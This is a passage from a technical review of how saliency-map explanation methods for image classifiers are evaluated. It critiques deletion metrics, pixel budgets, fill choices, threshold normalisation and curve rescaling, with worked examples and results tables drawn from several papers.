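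Elisha and colleagues blame IIA's third place on CDROP's supposed penalty for sparse maps, though elsewhere in the paper they object that CAUC and CDROP fail on dense maps. Both could be true, because a relative cut-off can delete too little from any map with an extreme peak. But the only anomaly they identify in their results is on convolutional networks, with maps they describe as focused, so it isn't an example of the failure on dense transformer maps that they warned about.

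Three of the four authors (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein) also helped to develop IIA, so they had an interest in treating its third place as a fault in the metric. That doesn't make them wrong, and IIA came first on two metrics they didn't design: ordinary deletion and CDS, a score for how far predictions shift after masking. But a metric isn't faulty just because it ranks methods differently from other metrics. CDROP measures the fall after a variable number of deletions, and Score-CAM may really produce a larger fall at its own stopping point.

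Score-CAM's CDROP is only 7% higher than IIA's, so a small difference in map size could also matter. Because of the size penalty, a map with 5.5% of its pixels above the cut-off needs a fall about 7% larger than a map with 5% to get the same score. The two maps differ by about 250 pixels, or roughly one transformer patch. Elisha and colleagues don't report how many pixels passed the cut-off for each method, so we cannot tell whether the penalty, a short deletion or the quality of the maps put IIA third.

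Descriptions of other maps show why these counts are needed. Elisha and colleagues call Integrated Gradients maps "coarse" and "diffuse", but on ResNet-50 the maps' Gini coefficient was 0.616, slightly higher than Grad-CAM's 0.597. Bright pixels can be scattered across the image and still hold most of the total value. The benchmark gives the same coefficient for GradientSHAP, the version of SHAP that Elisha and colleagues used. Yet GradientSHAP's CDROP was 5.63, against 7.54 for Integrated Gradients. The two studies used different images, but concentration alone probably doesn't explain that gap.

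### The missing experiment

The most useful missing figure is $n_\delta$, the number of δ-salient pixels, for each method and network. It is also the easiest to obtain, since counting pixels in a finished map doesn't require running the classifier again. Elisha and colleagues already had maps from five methods on two transformers. For each method, a table could give the median and spread of $n_\delta$ across images, the share of exact zeros, and the share of the map's total value above the cut-off. If Elisha and colleagues are right, many of the dense maps will have only a small share of their value above the cut-off. If raised backgrounds are the more common problem, $n_\delta$ will often be close to the total number of pixels in the image.

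The next step would be to vary δ, for example from 0.3 to 0.7, and check whether CAUC and CDROP still rank the methods in the same order. The experiment should include both sparse and dense maps, with and without min–max scaling. Attention rollout and Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16 would make a good first pair because their Gini coefficients differ widely. For CAUC, the researchers would also have to state where they stopped the sums, since the shared stopping point can change a ranking by itself.

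A ranking that changes with δ wouldn't prove the objection, because two maps can swap places as more pixels are deleted, even when both lose the same number. The experiment therefore needs a comparison in which the researchers set the number of deleted pixels directly and vary it over a similar range. If the rankings change much more when δ varies, and mainly for dense maps, the cut-off is causing the extra changes.

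## Deleting fixed fractions of the image instead

The number of pixels that CAUC and CDROP delete depends on the map's values and, for CAUC, on the other maps in the comparison. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha and colleagues avoid both dependencies by choosing the number in advance and using it for every map.

### Nine masks per map

Elisha and colleagues turn each map into a top-α mask, $M^\alpha$, which is 1 for the highest-ranked fraction α of the pixels and 0 for the rest. The damaged image is

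$$x_\alpha = x \odot (1 - M^\alpha),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two arrays pixel by pixel, so every masked pixel becomes zero, or black. They begin with α at 0.1, go up to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and summarise the nine results by the area under the curve. They took this procedure from the 2021 paper by Chefer, Gur and Wolf that introduced Transformer Attribution.

On a 224 by 224 image, the first mask covers 5,018 pixels and the last covers 45,158, whatever the map's values are. In the earlier example of a map with one round spot, a stray pixel three times as bright as the peak cut the number of δ-salient pixels from 1,742 to 1. With a 10% mask, the stray pixel replaces one other pixel, and the remaining 5,017 stay the same. Raising the background to half the peak made the whole image δ-salient, but it doesn't change the order of the pixels, so the mask stays the same. Adding a third map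 to a comparison also can't change the scores of the first two.

Deleting fixed fractions of the image answers the objection to the threshold, but the idea is not new. Ordinary deletion, run in batches of 10% with a black fill, would produce the same nine images. The new part is the quantity that Elisha and colleagues measure on those images.

### CCS and the group metrics

The main new metric is the Contrastive Contrastivity Score:

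$$\text{CCS} = \text{AUC}_\alpha\bigl[f_A(x_\alpha) - f_B(x_\alpha)\bigr].$$

Here $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the network's probabilities for two classes. In the experiments, A is the network's top class and B is the most probable other class in the same semantic group, such as another kind of car. If $g_k$ is the gap between the two probabilities after $10k$ per cent of the pixels are gone, the trapezoidal rule gives an area of

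$$0.1\left(\frac{g_1}{2} + g_2 + \dots + g_8 + \frac{g_9}{2}\right).$$

A higher CCS is better because the map in the formula explains B rather than A. Deleting the map's top pixels should therefore remove evidence for B and increase A's lead over B.

CCS has its own weakness when the rival class is improbable. Suppose a network gives cello a probability of 0.90 and violin 0.02. Removing all the evidence for violin would widen the gap by at most 0.04 if the other classes stayed the same. If that evidence lies on the instrument, deleting a tenth of the image there could easily lower the probability of cello as well. A map that ranks the bare wall behind the cello first would keep the gap near 0.88 for several steps, and could get a higher CCS without containing any information about cellos or violins. Elisha and colleagues had made a similar complaint about CAUC. The reverse test would avoid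 the problem by deleting the evidence for cello over violin and rewarding a large fall in the gap, since the bare wall would score badly.

The other three metrics concern groups of classes, and a higher score is better on each:

- Class Group Contrastivity (CGC), for questions such as "why a sports car and not another car?", averages the fall in the probability of A and the mean rise across the other classes in its group.
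- The Pointwise Group Score (PGS), for "why a car?", is the mean fall across all the classes in the group.
- The Contrastive Group Score (CGS), for "why a car and not a truck?", averages the mean fall in one group and the mean rise in the other.

Each is again an area over the nine masks. These are the scores for ViT-B on ImageNet:

| Method | CCS | CGC | PGS | CGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIA | 20.12 | 4.51 | 39.24 | 29.7 |
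| Transformer Attribution | 18.47 | 4.07 | 37.21 | 27.1 |
| Generic Attention Explainability | 18.24 | 3.99 | 36.59 | 26.7 |
| Gradient Rollout | 14.66 | 3.15 | 30.20 | 22.5 |
| Grad-CAM for transformers | 12.49 | 2.70 | 26.81 | 20.6 |

All four metrics rank the five methods in the same order. There are no CAUC or CDROP scores for these transformers, so we can't tell whether the old threshold would have ranked the methods differently.

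The table's scale is unclear. Each group has at least five classes, and class probabilities add up to 1, so the mean fall in probability across a group cannot exceed 0.2. If the scores were mean falls in percentage points, PGS could not exceed 20, but every PGS in the table does. The scale or the calculation must therefore differ from what the formula suggests. The scores can still be used to rank methods within a column.

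The scores are a poor basis for comparing columns, but Elisha and colleagues infer from the higher PGS and CGS scores that groups are easier to explain than single classes. CCS measures a gap between two probabilities, CGC halves the sum of two changes, and PGS averages over a whole group. A PGS of 39 therefore can't be compared with a CGC of 5, just as a CAUC can't be compared with a deletion AUC.

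### Sparse maps run out of ranked pixels

Deleting a fixed fraction of the image suits dense maps, because nearly every pixel has a distinct rank. On sparse maps, the mask can cover more pixels than the map ranks.

Suppose 5% of a map's pixels are non-zero, or 2,509 of them. The first 10% mask contains all of these and 2,509 zero-valued pixels, which are tied. At 50%, nine-tenths of the mask consists of tied pixels, and at 90% about 94% does. None of the nine masks depends on the order of the non-zero pixels, so reversing it to put the least important first would give exactly the same score.

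If the sorting routine keeps tied pixels in their stored order, the deletion removes them row by row from the top of the image. The first mask would remove about 11 rows along with the non-zero pixels, and the 50% mask would remove about 100 rows, nearly half the image. The curve would then depend heavily on how high in the frame the object is.

Elisha and colleagues' unclipped version of contrastive Grad-CAM mostly avoids this problem, because it ranks the pixels that favour the other class last. Xie and colleagues' clipped maps would do worse under the new rule.

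A map can run out of ranked pixels even if it isn't sparse. In *A matter of attitude*, Llorente, Boal and Sánchez-Úbeda (2023) split the usual gradient map by sign. Their "positive" map keeps only gradients above zero, which mark pixels that would raise the predicted class's score if brightened. Their "active" map keeps a gradient only if it is larger than the gradient for every other class. They blacked out pixels in blocks of 10%, with finer steps at the start, and measured how often the network kept its original prediction. For the active maps, the curve stopped falling after about 50% of the pixels, because the remaining values were zero and no more pixels were removed. For the positive maps, this happened at about 80%.

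The 80% figure is close to what one would expect. Each pixel has three colour channels, and the positive map takes the largest of the three clipped gradients. If each gradient were positive half the time, independently of the others, one pixel in eight would be zero. The positive maps are therefore dense, but a mask covering 90% of the image would still include some pixels tied at zero.

Trędowicz and colleagues give an example of how keeping a fixed fraction of pixels can lower a sparser map's score. Using their mask-search method, SEAMS, on 100 images, they kept only the top 10% of pixels and filled in the rest from the surroundings. Masks from a 50-step search preserved a class probability of 79.6%, but masks from a 500-step search preserved only 73.1%. In a test that covered the range up to 90%, the result instead rose from 64.9 to 68.3 with the longer search. Trędowicz and colleagues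 explain that longer searches make the masks sparser, so fewer pixels have a useful rank, but the test still keeps 10% of them. The longer search may also have changed which pixels rank highest, so sparsity may not explain the whole difference.

### The first step is too large

In most maps the top few per cent of pixels matter most, but using nine masks in steps of 10% gives no measurement within that range. In Xie and colleagues' comparison of four base methods, the average number of δ-salient pixels was always below 5,018, the number in the first mask. On average, then, the first mask deletes the entire region that CAUC and CDROP test.

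Suppose deleting the top 1% of pixels in one map lowers the probability of a class from 0.8 to zero, while another map's top 9% must be deleted for the same drop. If pixels are deleted in small steps, the two deletion AUCs differ by 0.08 × 0.8, or 0.064. That is more than four times the gap between RISE and LIME in Petsiuk and colleagues' test. If the masks instead cover fixed fractions from 10% to 90% of the image, both probabilities are already zero at the first mask, and the two curves are identical.

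Finer steps solve this but require more runs of the classifier. In one of their tests, Trędowicz and colleagues use 128 levels between 0 and 90%, which puts about 355 pixels between one level and the next. Doubling the mask each time, from 0.5% to 1%, 2%, 4% and so on up to 64%, requires fewer runs. It uses eight masks, one fewer than Elisha and colleagues use, and five of the eight cover less than 10% of the image. The area under the curve would still give the first tenth of the image only a tenth of the weight, so the scores at the small masks need to be reported separately.

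The smallest useful step depends on the map. A transformer map that gives one value to each of 196 patches can't order the pixels inside a patch. A 10% mask covers 19.6 patches, so unless the program smooths the map, which part of the twentieth patch gets deleted depends on how the sorting routine breaks ties. It is better to delete whole patches from such a map's ranking, which makes the smallest step one patch, or about 0.5% of the image.

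### Stopping early or shuffling the zeros

Stopping when each map's non-zero pixels run out would avoid the ties, but the number of pixels deleted would again depend on the map's values. Dividing the sum by the total number of pixels would then favour shorter tests, as it does with CAUC.

One can instead keep the full axis and repeat the last measurement to the end. Llorente and colleagues' curves have flat tails of this kind. Stopping early then doesn't help a map with one non-zero pixel, because its curve usually stays high to the end, which gives it a poor deletion score.

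The flat tail puts sparse maps at a disadvantage, though. Suppose a sparse map and a dense map both lower the probability from 0.8 to 0.2 within the first 5% of the image. If the sparse map's curve stays at 0.2, its tail adds 0.19 to the area. If the dense map's curve continues in a straight line to zero, because deleting nearly the whole picture destroys the prediction anyway, its tail adds only 0.095. The dense map scores better by almost 0.1, even though the two did equally well while both had pixels to rank. A similar effect may have influenced Llorente and colleagues' results. Their positive maps scored as well as or better than their active maps on all six combinations of network and data set, by up to 0.04. This surprised them, and they suspected the black fill, but the active maps' curves also went flat much earlier.

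Researchers can avoid the tail of the pixel ranking by choosing a small deletion budget before they compute any maps. Each map in the comparison then needs enough non-zero pixels to fill that budget, and researchers should report how many maps have too few.

If the test has to go further, the program can shuffle the tied pixels. This removes the bias towards the top of the image but adds noise. Repeating the deletion ten times with new shuffles and averaging the results cuts that noise by a factor of about three. For an average over thousands of images, one shuffle per image is probably enough, since the noise from different images largely cancels out. Repeats matter more for comparing two maps of a single image.

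Shuffling the zero-valued pixels doesn't put them in a meaningful order, so once the non-zero pixels are gone, the curve shows how the network responds to random deletion. Deleting scattered pixels also differs from deleting a single block, and how much it degrades the network's performance depends on the values that replace the deleted pixels.

### What replaces a deleted pixel

Deleting a pixel means replacing its value with another. Even if the metric deletes exactly 10% of the image for every map, the choice of replacement values can determine which map scores best.

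The fill colour can change which pixel the best map ranks higher, even for a model that only multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds up the results. Filling pixel $i$ with brightness $c$ lowers this model's score by $w_i(x_i - c)$, where $x_i$ is the original brightness and $w_i$ is the weight. Suppose one pixel has a brightness of 0.5 and a weight of 2, and another has a brightness of 0.9 and a weight of 1. Filling with black ($c = 0$) lowers the score by 1.0 for the first pixel and 0.9 for the second, so the best map ranks the first pixel higher. Filling with mid-grey ($c = 0.5$) has no effect for the first pixel and lowers the score by 0.4 for the second, so the best map ranks the second pixel higher.

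In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) analyse the same kind of linear model and prove that gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE all give the best possible order when the fill is zero. They conclude that the plain gradient gives the best order when noise between 0 and 1 is added to each deleted pixel. The sign in that second result looks wrong, because such noise raises the model's score wherever the weight is positive. The score therefore falls fastest when the pixels with the most negative weights are deleted first, whereas the plain gradient starts with the most positive ones. Their broader conclusion still holds after correcting the sign, because the best order still changes with the fill.

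They also tested real networks, starting with a ResNet50, on which they ran deletion with more than 15 explanation methods and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The 11 fills included black, random colours, two kinds of noise, the average colour of the data set or of the image, and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the fill. Deletion was just as unstable on a vision transformer, for which they used nine fills and 6,000 explanations. They present the rankings as charts and give no single figure for how much the order changed, but the instability on both kinds of network is strong evidence that a ranking from one fill may not hold for another.

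Picard and colleagues argue that a fill should remove information without producing images far from the network's training data. They measured information removal by the drop in the network's raw class scores, and closeness to the training data by the distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. None of the common fills did well on both measures. Those that removed more information also moved the images further from the training data.

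Gevaert and colleagues explain that several of the simple remedies have the same difficulty. Replacing a pixel with the average colour barely changes it if it is already close to that colour. Constant colours and noise create sharp edges and fine texture that natural images don't have, and blur can leave the original information in place. Only the first of Elisha and colleagues' nine masks is within the 15% limit that Gevaert and colleagues use, and in five of the nine, at least half of the picture is black.

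The late masks add little to the area under the ordinary deletion curve, because the class usually has a low probability by that stage. Picard and colleagues found that about 80% of the deletion score came from images still fairly close to the training data. Insertion starts from an almost completely altered image, and about 80% of its score came from images far from the training data, though its rankings were more stable than deletion's.

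The late masks could affect a contrastive score more, because the fill itself can favour one class. When Picard and colleagues gave a ResNet50 images that consisted only of a fill, the network confidently predicted a class for most of the fills. If a black fill favoured class B over class A, deleting pixels would seem to strengthen B as α approached 0.9, whichever pixels the map highlighted.

They propose generating a separate fill for each network by optimising an image until the activations just before the network's final layer are close to zero. This fill offered a better balance between removing information and staying near the training data. That doesn't prove that it ranks explanation methods correctly, because there is no correct ranking to compare with. A fill made for one network also can't be reused for another. They also tried subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score,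 which earlier researchers had suggested as a way to make rankings stable, but in a test with ten fills and 12 methods, the ranking still depended on the fill.

### Filling from the neighbours

ROAD, which Rong and colleagues introduced in 2022, estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise to keep the damaged image realistic. Trędowicz and colleagues ran it on a ViT-B/16 alongside a test that replaces missing pixels with the average colour, using the same photographs and maps for both. The table shows five of their ten methods. DAVE and LeGrad are gradient-based methods for transformers, and iGOS++ optimises a mask, as SEAMS does. The first four columns measure how well the highest-ranked pixels preserve the prediction, so higher is better. The last column gives results for deleting the highest-ranked pixels first, so lower is better.

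| Method | Average colour, full range | ROAD, full range | ROAD, top 10% kept | ROAD, top 20% kept | ROAD, top pixels deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 68.1 | 80.2 | 74.2 | 80.2 | 39.7 |
| DAVE | 61.9 | 76.7 | 56.4 | 70.7 | 64.7 |
| iGOS++ | 59.3 | 76.2 | 42.8 | 67.5 | 27.4 |
| LeGrad | 56.4 | 71.3 | 26.0 | 53.4 | 23.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 54.0 | 83.1 | 51.0 | 75.3 | 51.2 |

Integrated Gradients ranked eighth of the ten methods when the deleted pixels were filled with the average colour, and first when they were filled using ROAD. The ROAD test started at 10% of the pixels and the other at zero, but that small difference is unlikely to explain such a large change in rank. Both tests applied the same budgets to every map, so a ranking can depend on the fill even when the budgets are equal.

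The pixel budget can change how methods rank even when the fill stays the same. DAVE beat Integrated Gradients with the top 10% of pixels kept, but lost to it with 20%. LeGrad did badly at keeping the prediction with few pixels but was among the best at destroying it. Trędowicz and colleagues attribute such reversals to the different aims of the tests. A small set of pixels may be enough to recognise an object without being necessary, because the rest of the object is enough too. Most methods also eventually recover the original prediction as more pixels are kept, so testing over the full range hides their differences at small budgets. SEAMS looks best when few pixels remain, which is close to what it was designed for.

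ROAD is also biased towards pixels that are spread evenly, because it can reconstruct much of the picture between them. As a control, Trędowicz and colleagues kept a random scatter of pixels, chosen without regard to what the network uses, and let ROAD fill in the rest. On 100 images with a smaller transformer, keeping a random 10% of pixels preserved a class probability of 51.6%. Keeping the top 10% according to Integrated Gradients preserved only 28.3%, compared with 58.8% for SEAMS and 13.5% for a solid box in the centre.

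When a program shuffles tied zeros, it deletes scattered pixels. If ROAD restores them from their neighbours, the prediction may hardly change for a long stretch of the curve. If the program blackens them instead, the specks across the picture could ruin the prediction quickly. A sparse map's score would then depend mostly on the fill.

The size of the effect varies from image to image. Trędowicz and colleagues tested SEAMS masks for ten images, filling the unselected pixels first with grey and then with a blurred copy of the original, the fill closest to the one used in the search. The average class probability was 0.68 with grey and 0.93 with blur. For a photograph of a spaniel, the probability was 0.34 with grey and 0.93 with blur, while for a carousel it was 0.97 with both, so a correction that assumed the same effect for every image would fail.

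### The claim that the trends held

Elisha and colleagues knew about the problem. They used black in the published results, but report that they also tried other fills and that "trends in performance remained consistent". The main text lists blur, uniform noise and the alternatives in an earlier article by Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee. The appendix lists blur and texture-preserving inpainting, but neither it nor the main text gives scores for these other fills.

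The claim could be true despite the instability that Picard and colleagues found. A comparison of five methods has far fewer close pairs than one of 15, and some of the gaps are wide. On ViT-B, IIA's CCS is 61% higher than Grad-CAM's, so changing the fill might well leave their order unchanged. Transformer Attribution and Generic Attention Explainability differ by only about 1%, so their order is much more likely to change. "Trends" might also mean only that IIA stayed first.

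Without the scores, the claim is weak evidence against two sets of published results in which the fill changed the ranking. Trędowicz and colleagues' results are especially relevant because they are for a ViT-B/16, the same type of network as in the table of CCS scores. Elisha and colleagues could settle the question for their own methods by publishing the four scores for each fill, with the smaller masks included.

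## Normalising the threshold, the budget or the curve

When researchers delete the same share of every image, a map's values no longer determine how much is deleted. Researchers also make scores comparable by normalising, which can mean changing the quantity that the cut-off is a fraction of, measuring the deletion budget in information instead of pixels, or rescaling the curve afterwards. None of these methods was designed for deletion tests on dense maps, although the work on cut-offs dealt with much the same problem.

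### A percentile instead of the maximum

The problem with relative thresholds came up years earlier in weakly supervised object localisation, where a network trained only on image labels, such as "monkey", is used to draw a box around an object. The usual method starts from a class activation map (CAM), the forerunner of Grad-CAM, which is a weighted sum of the network's last feature channels. The method then keeps the pixels above a fraction of the map's maximum, often 0.2, and draws a box around the largest connected region. A box usually counts as correct if its overlap with a box drawn by a person is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

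*Rethinking Class Activation Mapping for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Bae, Noh and Kim, 2020) argues that the maximum is a poor reference for setting the threshold. Many channels peak at the same small spot, such as a monkey's head, so their sum is far higher there than on the rest of the body. In one of the paper's examples, the highest value is 0.239, and a threshold at a fifth of that keeps 23% of the pixels. In a flatter map with a maximum of 0.032, the same rule keeps 40%.

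They replaced the maximum with the 90th percentile, $P_{90}$, which is the value that a tenth of the pixels exceed:

$$\text{cut-off} = 0.35 \times P_{90}(H).$$

The cut-off for the peaked map falls from 0.048 to 0.028, and both maps then keep about 35% of their pixels. With VGG16, an older standard network, this change alone raised the share of correct boxes from 53.7% to 65.9% on bird photographs and from 59.7% to 62.1% on ImageNet.

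Class activation maps rarely contain exact zeros because each value is a sum over hundreds of channels with positive and negative weights. Of these repairs, the percentile rule therefore comes closest to solving the problem of dense maps, although it was designed to produce better bounding boxes.

The earlier example of a map with one round spot shows how such a rule would affect $n_\delta$. The table also includes a cut-off at five times the map's mean, where five is only an illustration. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019) used a cut-off scaled by the mean for localisation, as well as one on the raw values and one that kept a fixed share of the image.

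| Cut-off | Spot alone | One stray pixel at 3 | Background raised to 0.3 | Values below 0.15 set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the maximum | 1,742 | 1 | 3,149 | 1,742 |
| 0.35 × 90th percentile | 7,656 | 7,656 | 50,176 | 50,176 |
| Half the 99th percentile | 2,244 | 2,244 | 4,106 | 2,244 |
| Five times the mean | 3,480 | 3,477 | 0 | 3,888 |

Both percentile rules solve the problem of the stray bright pixel. But when the 90th percentile is positive, a cut-off at 0.35 times its value keeps at least a tenth of the image, which is more than any of the average counts in Xie and colleagues' comparison of base methods. A deletion test that focuses on the top few per cent would need a higher percentile, such as the 99th.

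The last column shows a failure on sparse maps. Fewer than a tenth of the pixels are non-zero, so the 90th percentile is zero and every pixel meets the cut-off. Bae and colleagues count only pixels strictly above the cut-off, which would leave the 4,768 non-zero ones. They considered only percentiles from the 80th upwards, because with small objects even the 80th can be close to zero. Xie and colleagues intended their half-maximum rule for maps with many zeros, whereas a percentile works best on maps with few.

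Normalising by the 99th percentile also fails on some dense maps. The strongest example for Elisha and colleagues' objection had one patch at 1.0 and 195 at 0.4. A single patch is only 0.5% of the image, so the 99th percentile is 0.4 and the cut-off falls to 0.2. The metric then deletes all 196 patches instead of one, and neither deletion gives a useful test.

Lowering the fraction below 1 also makes the amount deleted depend more on the saliency values. At a fraction of 1, the cut-off is the 90th percentile itself, which deletes 10% of the image whatever the values are, apart from ties, and so gives the same result as a top-α mask.

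### Outliers at the bottom

With the raised background in the table, one rule deletes the whole image and another deletes nothing. Min–max scaling would prevent both failures by subtracting the background, unless the map also has a few unusually low pixels.

Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021) found in *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* that this happens often. Some class activation maps have a small area of very low values. Subtracting the minimum then raises all the other values, and the box covers almost the whole image. On the bird photographs, nearly every map whose lowest value was below −0.07 produced a wrong box. Bae and colleagues' code also subtracts the minimum, so it has the same weakness.

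Kim and colleagues proposed inferior value removal, which subtracts a low or middle percentile $P_p$ instead of the minimum:

$$H'(x) = \frac{H(x) - P_p(H)}{\max(H) - P_p(H)}.$$

They compared four ways of scaling the maps, using the best threshold for each. The table shows their results for ordinary class activation maps, averaged over three networks. The ImageNet and bird scores are percentages of correct boxes, averaged over three standards of overlap. The OpenImages scores measure how well the highlighted pixels match an outline of the object.

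| Scaling | ImageNet | Birds | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min–max | 62.36 | 61.13 | 60.01 |
| Division by the maximum | 63.50 | 62.37 | 61.37 |
| Division by the 90th percentile, after subtracting the minimum | 63.57 | 60.23 | 57.21 |
| Inferior value removal | 64.18 | 64.29 | 60.62 |

In Bae and colleagues' test on birds, the percentile rule scored 12 points higher than the maximum rule, but here it scores two points lower. The networks and the scoring differ, but much of the original gain probably came from a better choice of fraction, since Bae and colleagues used one fixed fraction for each rule.

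In a deletion test, inferior value removal would solve the problem that a low outlier causes for min–max scaling. If the round spot's background rises to 0.5 and one stray pixel is zero, subtracting the median reduces the pixel count from almost the whole image to about 1,742. A stray bright pixel would still reduce the count to one, because the formula divides by the maximum.

Someone also has to choose the percentile to subtract. On held-out images with labelled boxes, Kim and colleagues found the best value between the 45th and 60th percentile for birds and between the 25th and 35th for ImageNet. On OpenImages, any removal made the result worse, and they used the 5th percentile.

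### Trying every threshold

Kim and colleagues took the idea of giving each method its best threshold from *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020). Choe and colleagues call a fixed threshold misleading because the ideal value depends heavily on the data and the network. They try every threshold and report each method's highest share of correct boxes. If the test images have object outlines, they instead calculate precision (the share of highlighted pixels that lie on the object) and recall (the share of the object that the map highlights) at every threshold, and take the area under the resulting curve. They choose other settings on a separate set of labelled images, with ten per class for ImageNet and about five for the birds.

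Published accuracy on the birds, which requires both the class and the box to be correct, had risen from 49.4% for the original class activation maps to 62.3% for a later method. Under the new rules, five later methods showed no major improvement over the original. Choe and colleagues attribute the apparent improvement partly to researchers choosing the threshold in different ways. This is a good reason to distrust a ranking by CAUC or CDROP at δ = 0.5 alone.

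The search for the best threshold doesn't carry over to deletion, because it needs a box or outline drawn by a person to define "best". In a deletion test, δ would have to be chosen by optimising the score itself. Optimising CAUC would always give δ = 1, which leaves only the highest-valued pixel and the smallest possible sum. For CDROP, the choice would depend on the assumed size penalty.

A sweep can average over all thresholds, but its meaning depends on the horizontal axis. If the axis is the share of pixels removed, the sweep is the ordinary deletion curve. If the axis is δ, the result still depends on the saliency values. For the four-patch image, the average probability over all δ from 0 to 1 is 0.26 for the original map, 0.21 for the flatter softmax version and 0.40 for the sharper one, although all three maps have a deletion AUC of 0.30. The flatter map has the best δ average because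 more of its patches are removed at most thresholds.

The OpenImages scores in the table above show a similar effect. Choe and colleagues' precision–recall measure uses every threshold, but it applies each one to all the images. The first three scalings only shift and stretch the values, so they don't change the order of pixels within an image. The score still ranges from 57.21 to 61.37 because the scalings change how pixels in one image compare with pixels in another.

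Two parts of the localisation work do carry over. The first is reporting results at many thresholds. *Region-CAM* (2025) does this for a new localisation method, which it reports as better than three others at every threshold. Similarly, if one map method had the best CDROP at every δ from 0.3 to 0.7, its win would not depend on the choice of 0.5.

The other option is to use held-out images. For each method, a researcher could choose the δ that makes the average $n_\delta$ equal to 5% of the image on one set of photographs, then run the test on another set. This requires no boxes and would stop one method from deleting far more than another on average, though it wouldn't equalise the counts on individual images. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025), a localisation study on radar images, warns that a fixed threshold can work poorly for some images,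 since the best of the three fractions it tried varied from image to image.

### Counting information instead of pixels

Blurring the same number of pixels doesn't always remove the same amount of detail. A patch of clear sky hardly changes when blurred, while the same area of feathers loses a lot. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov et al., 2019) addressed this with Performance Information Curves, and also introduced a method for scoring whole regions of an image.

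Their test starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the highest-ranked pixels in stages. At each stage they compress the image and use the file size to estimate how much information it contains. The curve plots the classifier's accuracy or probability against this estimate, and a higher curve is better.

Suppose the blurred copy of a bird photograph takes up 20 kilobytes and the original 100, so 80 are missing. Two masks each restore 5% of the pixels. Mask A restores part of a finely patterned wing, which brings the file to 32 kilobytes, or 15% of the missing information, and raises the probability of the correct class from 0.1 to 0.5. Mask B restores the bill and the smooth sky around it, which brings the file to 23.2 kilobytes, or 4% of the missing information, and raises the probability to 0.4. Mask A does better when the masks are compared at equal area, but mask B would do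 better at equal information if the first 4% restored by mask A had raised the probability only to 0.2.

This budget doesn't need $n_\delta$, because the pixels are restored in ranked order. As in ordinary deletion, tied zeros are a problem, but dense maps cause no special difficulty.

File size is also only a rough guide to what a classifier can use. Grass takes many bytes to store but may reveal little about the bird standing on it. Scattered pixels create edges that compress badly, so the measure could favour methods that highlight compact regions, such as XRAI. It would be awkward to use with black deletions, because black specks on a smooth sky make the file larger even though they remove part of the picture.

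### Rescaling between two endpoints

The curve itself may also need correcting, because images start and end at different probabilities. Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, a paper on a gradient-based explanation method, rescale each probability $c_s$ along the deletion curve by

$$\tilde c_s = \frac{c_s - p_{\text{blur}}}{p_{\text{orig}} - p_{\text{blur}}},$$

where $p_{\text{orig}}$ is the probability for the original image and $p_{\text{blur}}$ the probability for a fully blurred one. They set results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1. If deletion lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.5 in one image and from 0.5 to 0.3 in another, and both would end at 0.1, each curve is now at 0.5. Both maps have removed half of what there was to lose.

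Rescaling would also help with the average CDROP, in which comparisons with a low initial score, such as banjo against acoustic guitar, contribute almost nothing. It would make every comparison start at 1.

Rescaling is even more useful for models that write text. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested maps for a model that answers questions about pictures. It measured the likelihood of the model's own answer, rescaled so that a blank image scores 0 and the intact image 100, and fixed the budget at 5%, 15% and 30% of the pixels. On captions for COCO photographs, deleting the top 5% left a score of 84.4 for raw attention and 84.8 for attention rollout, whose maps are dense. At 30%, the scores were 73.5 and 58.5. These comparisons were possible because the budgets were equal, since rescaling only put different answers on a common scale.

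Applying the formula to CAUC shows why it can't replace an equal budget. If $a$ is the contrastive score of the intact image and $b$ that of the fully perturbed one, then

$$\text{rescaled CAUC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n_\delta}\frac{s(r)-b}{a-b}.$$

If a map is useless, deleting its pixels changes nothing, so every term is 1 and the score is $n_\delta/n$, which is just the share of pixels above the cut-off. The useless cello map that earlier beat a much larger map on CAUC would therefore still beat it, scoring 0.047 against 0.124 if $b$ is zero.

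Rescaling also can't change which of two full deletion curves is better for a single image, as long as the results aren't clipped. Shanklin and colleagues explain that shifting scores and multiplying them by a positive factor doesn't change the ranking of explanations if the shift and the factor don't depend on the explanation. Here both depend only on the image, the model and the fill.

However, rescaling can change which method has the better average over many images. Suppose method A's deletion AUC is 0.04 lower than method B's on an image where the probability can fall by 0.8, and B's is 0.01 lower than A's on another image where it can fall by only 0.05. The raw average favours A. Dividing by these gaps turns the differences into 0.05 and 0.20, so the second image decides the comparison and B wins. Martino and Tschiatschek set a lower limit on the denominator to prevent division by zero,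 but a very small gap would still have this effect. Researchers could leave out images where the gap is below a stated minimum, chosen before they compute any maps.

Clipping negative scores to zero hides some failures. In Gong and colleagues' insertion test on another dataset, OpenPSG, restoring the top 5% of pixels chosen by AttnLRP gave a score of −11.8, meaning the model gave its own answer a lower probability with those pixels than with a blank image. Clipping would have given this map the same score as one that had no effect.

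The fill still matters after rescaling. Martino and Tschiatschek found that Blur Integrated Gradients, which builds its maps by gradually blurring the image, did best among the existing methods on deletion and insertion. They suggest it may have been helped by their test, which also replaced pixels with blurred ones.

### Comparison with a random order

A deletion curve can also fall quickly because the network loses accuracy whichever pixels are removed. Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, had to separate this effect from the quality of the map because they were comparing three networks, one of which had been trained on noisy images. They deleted pixels in steps of 5%, up to 45%, and repeated the test with a map of random noise. They then rescaled the accuracy at each step so that the random map always scored 1. A deletion score below 1 means that removing the pixels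 chosen by the map reduced accuracy more than removing random ones.

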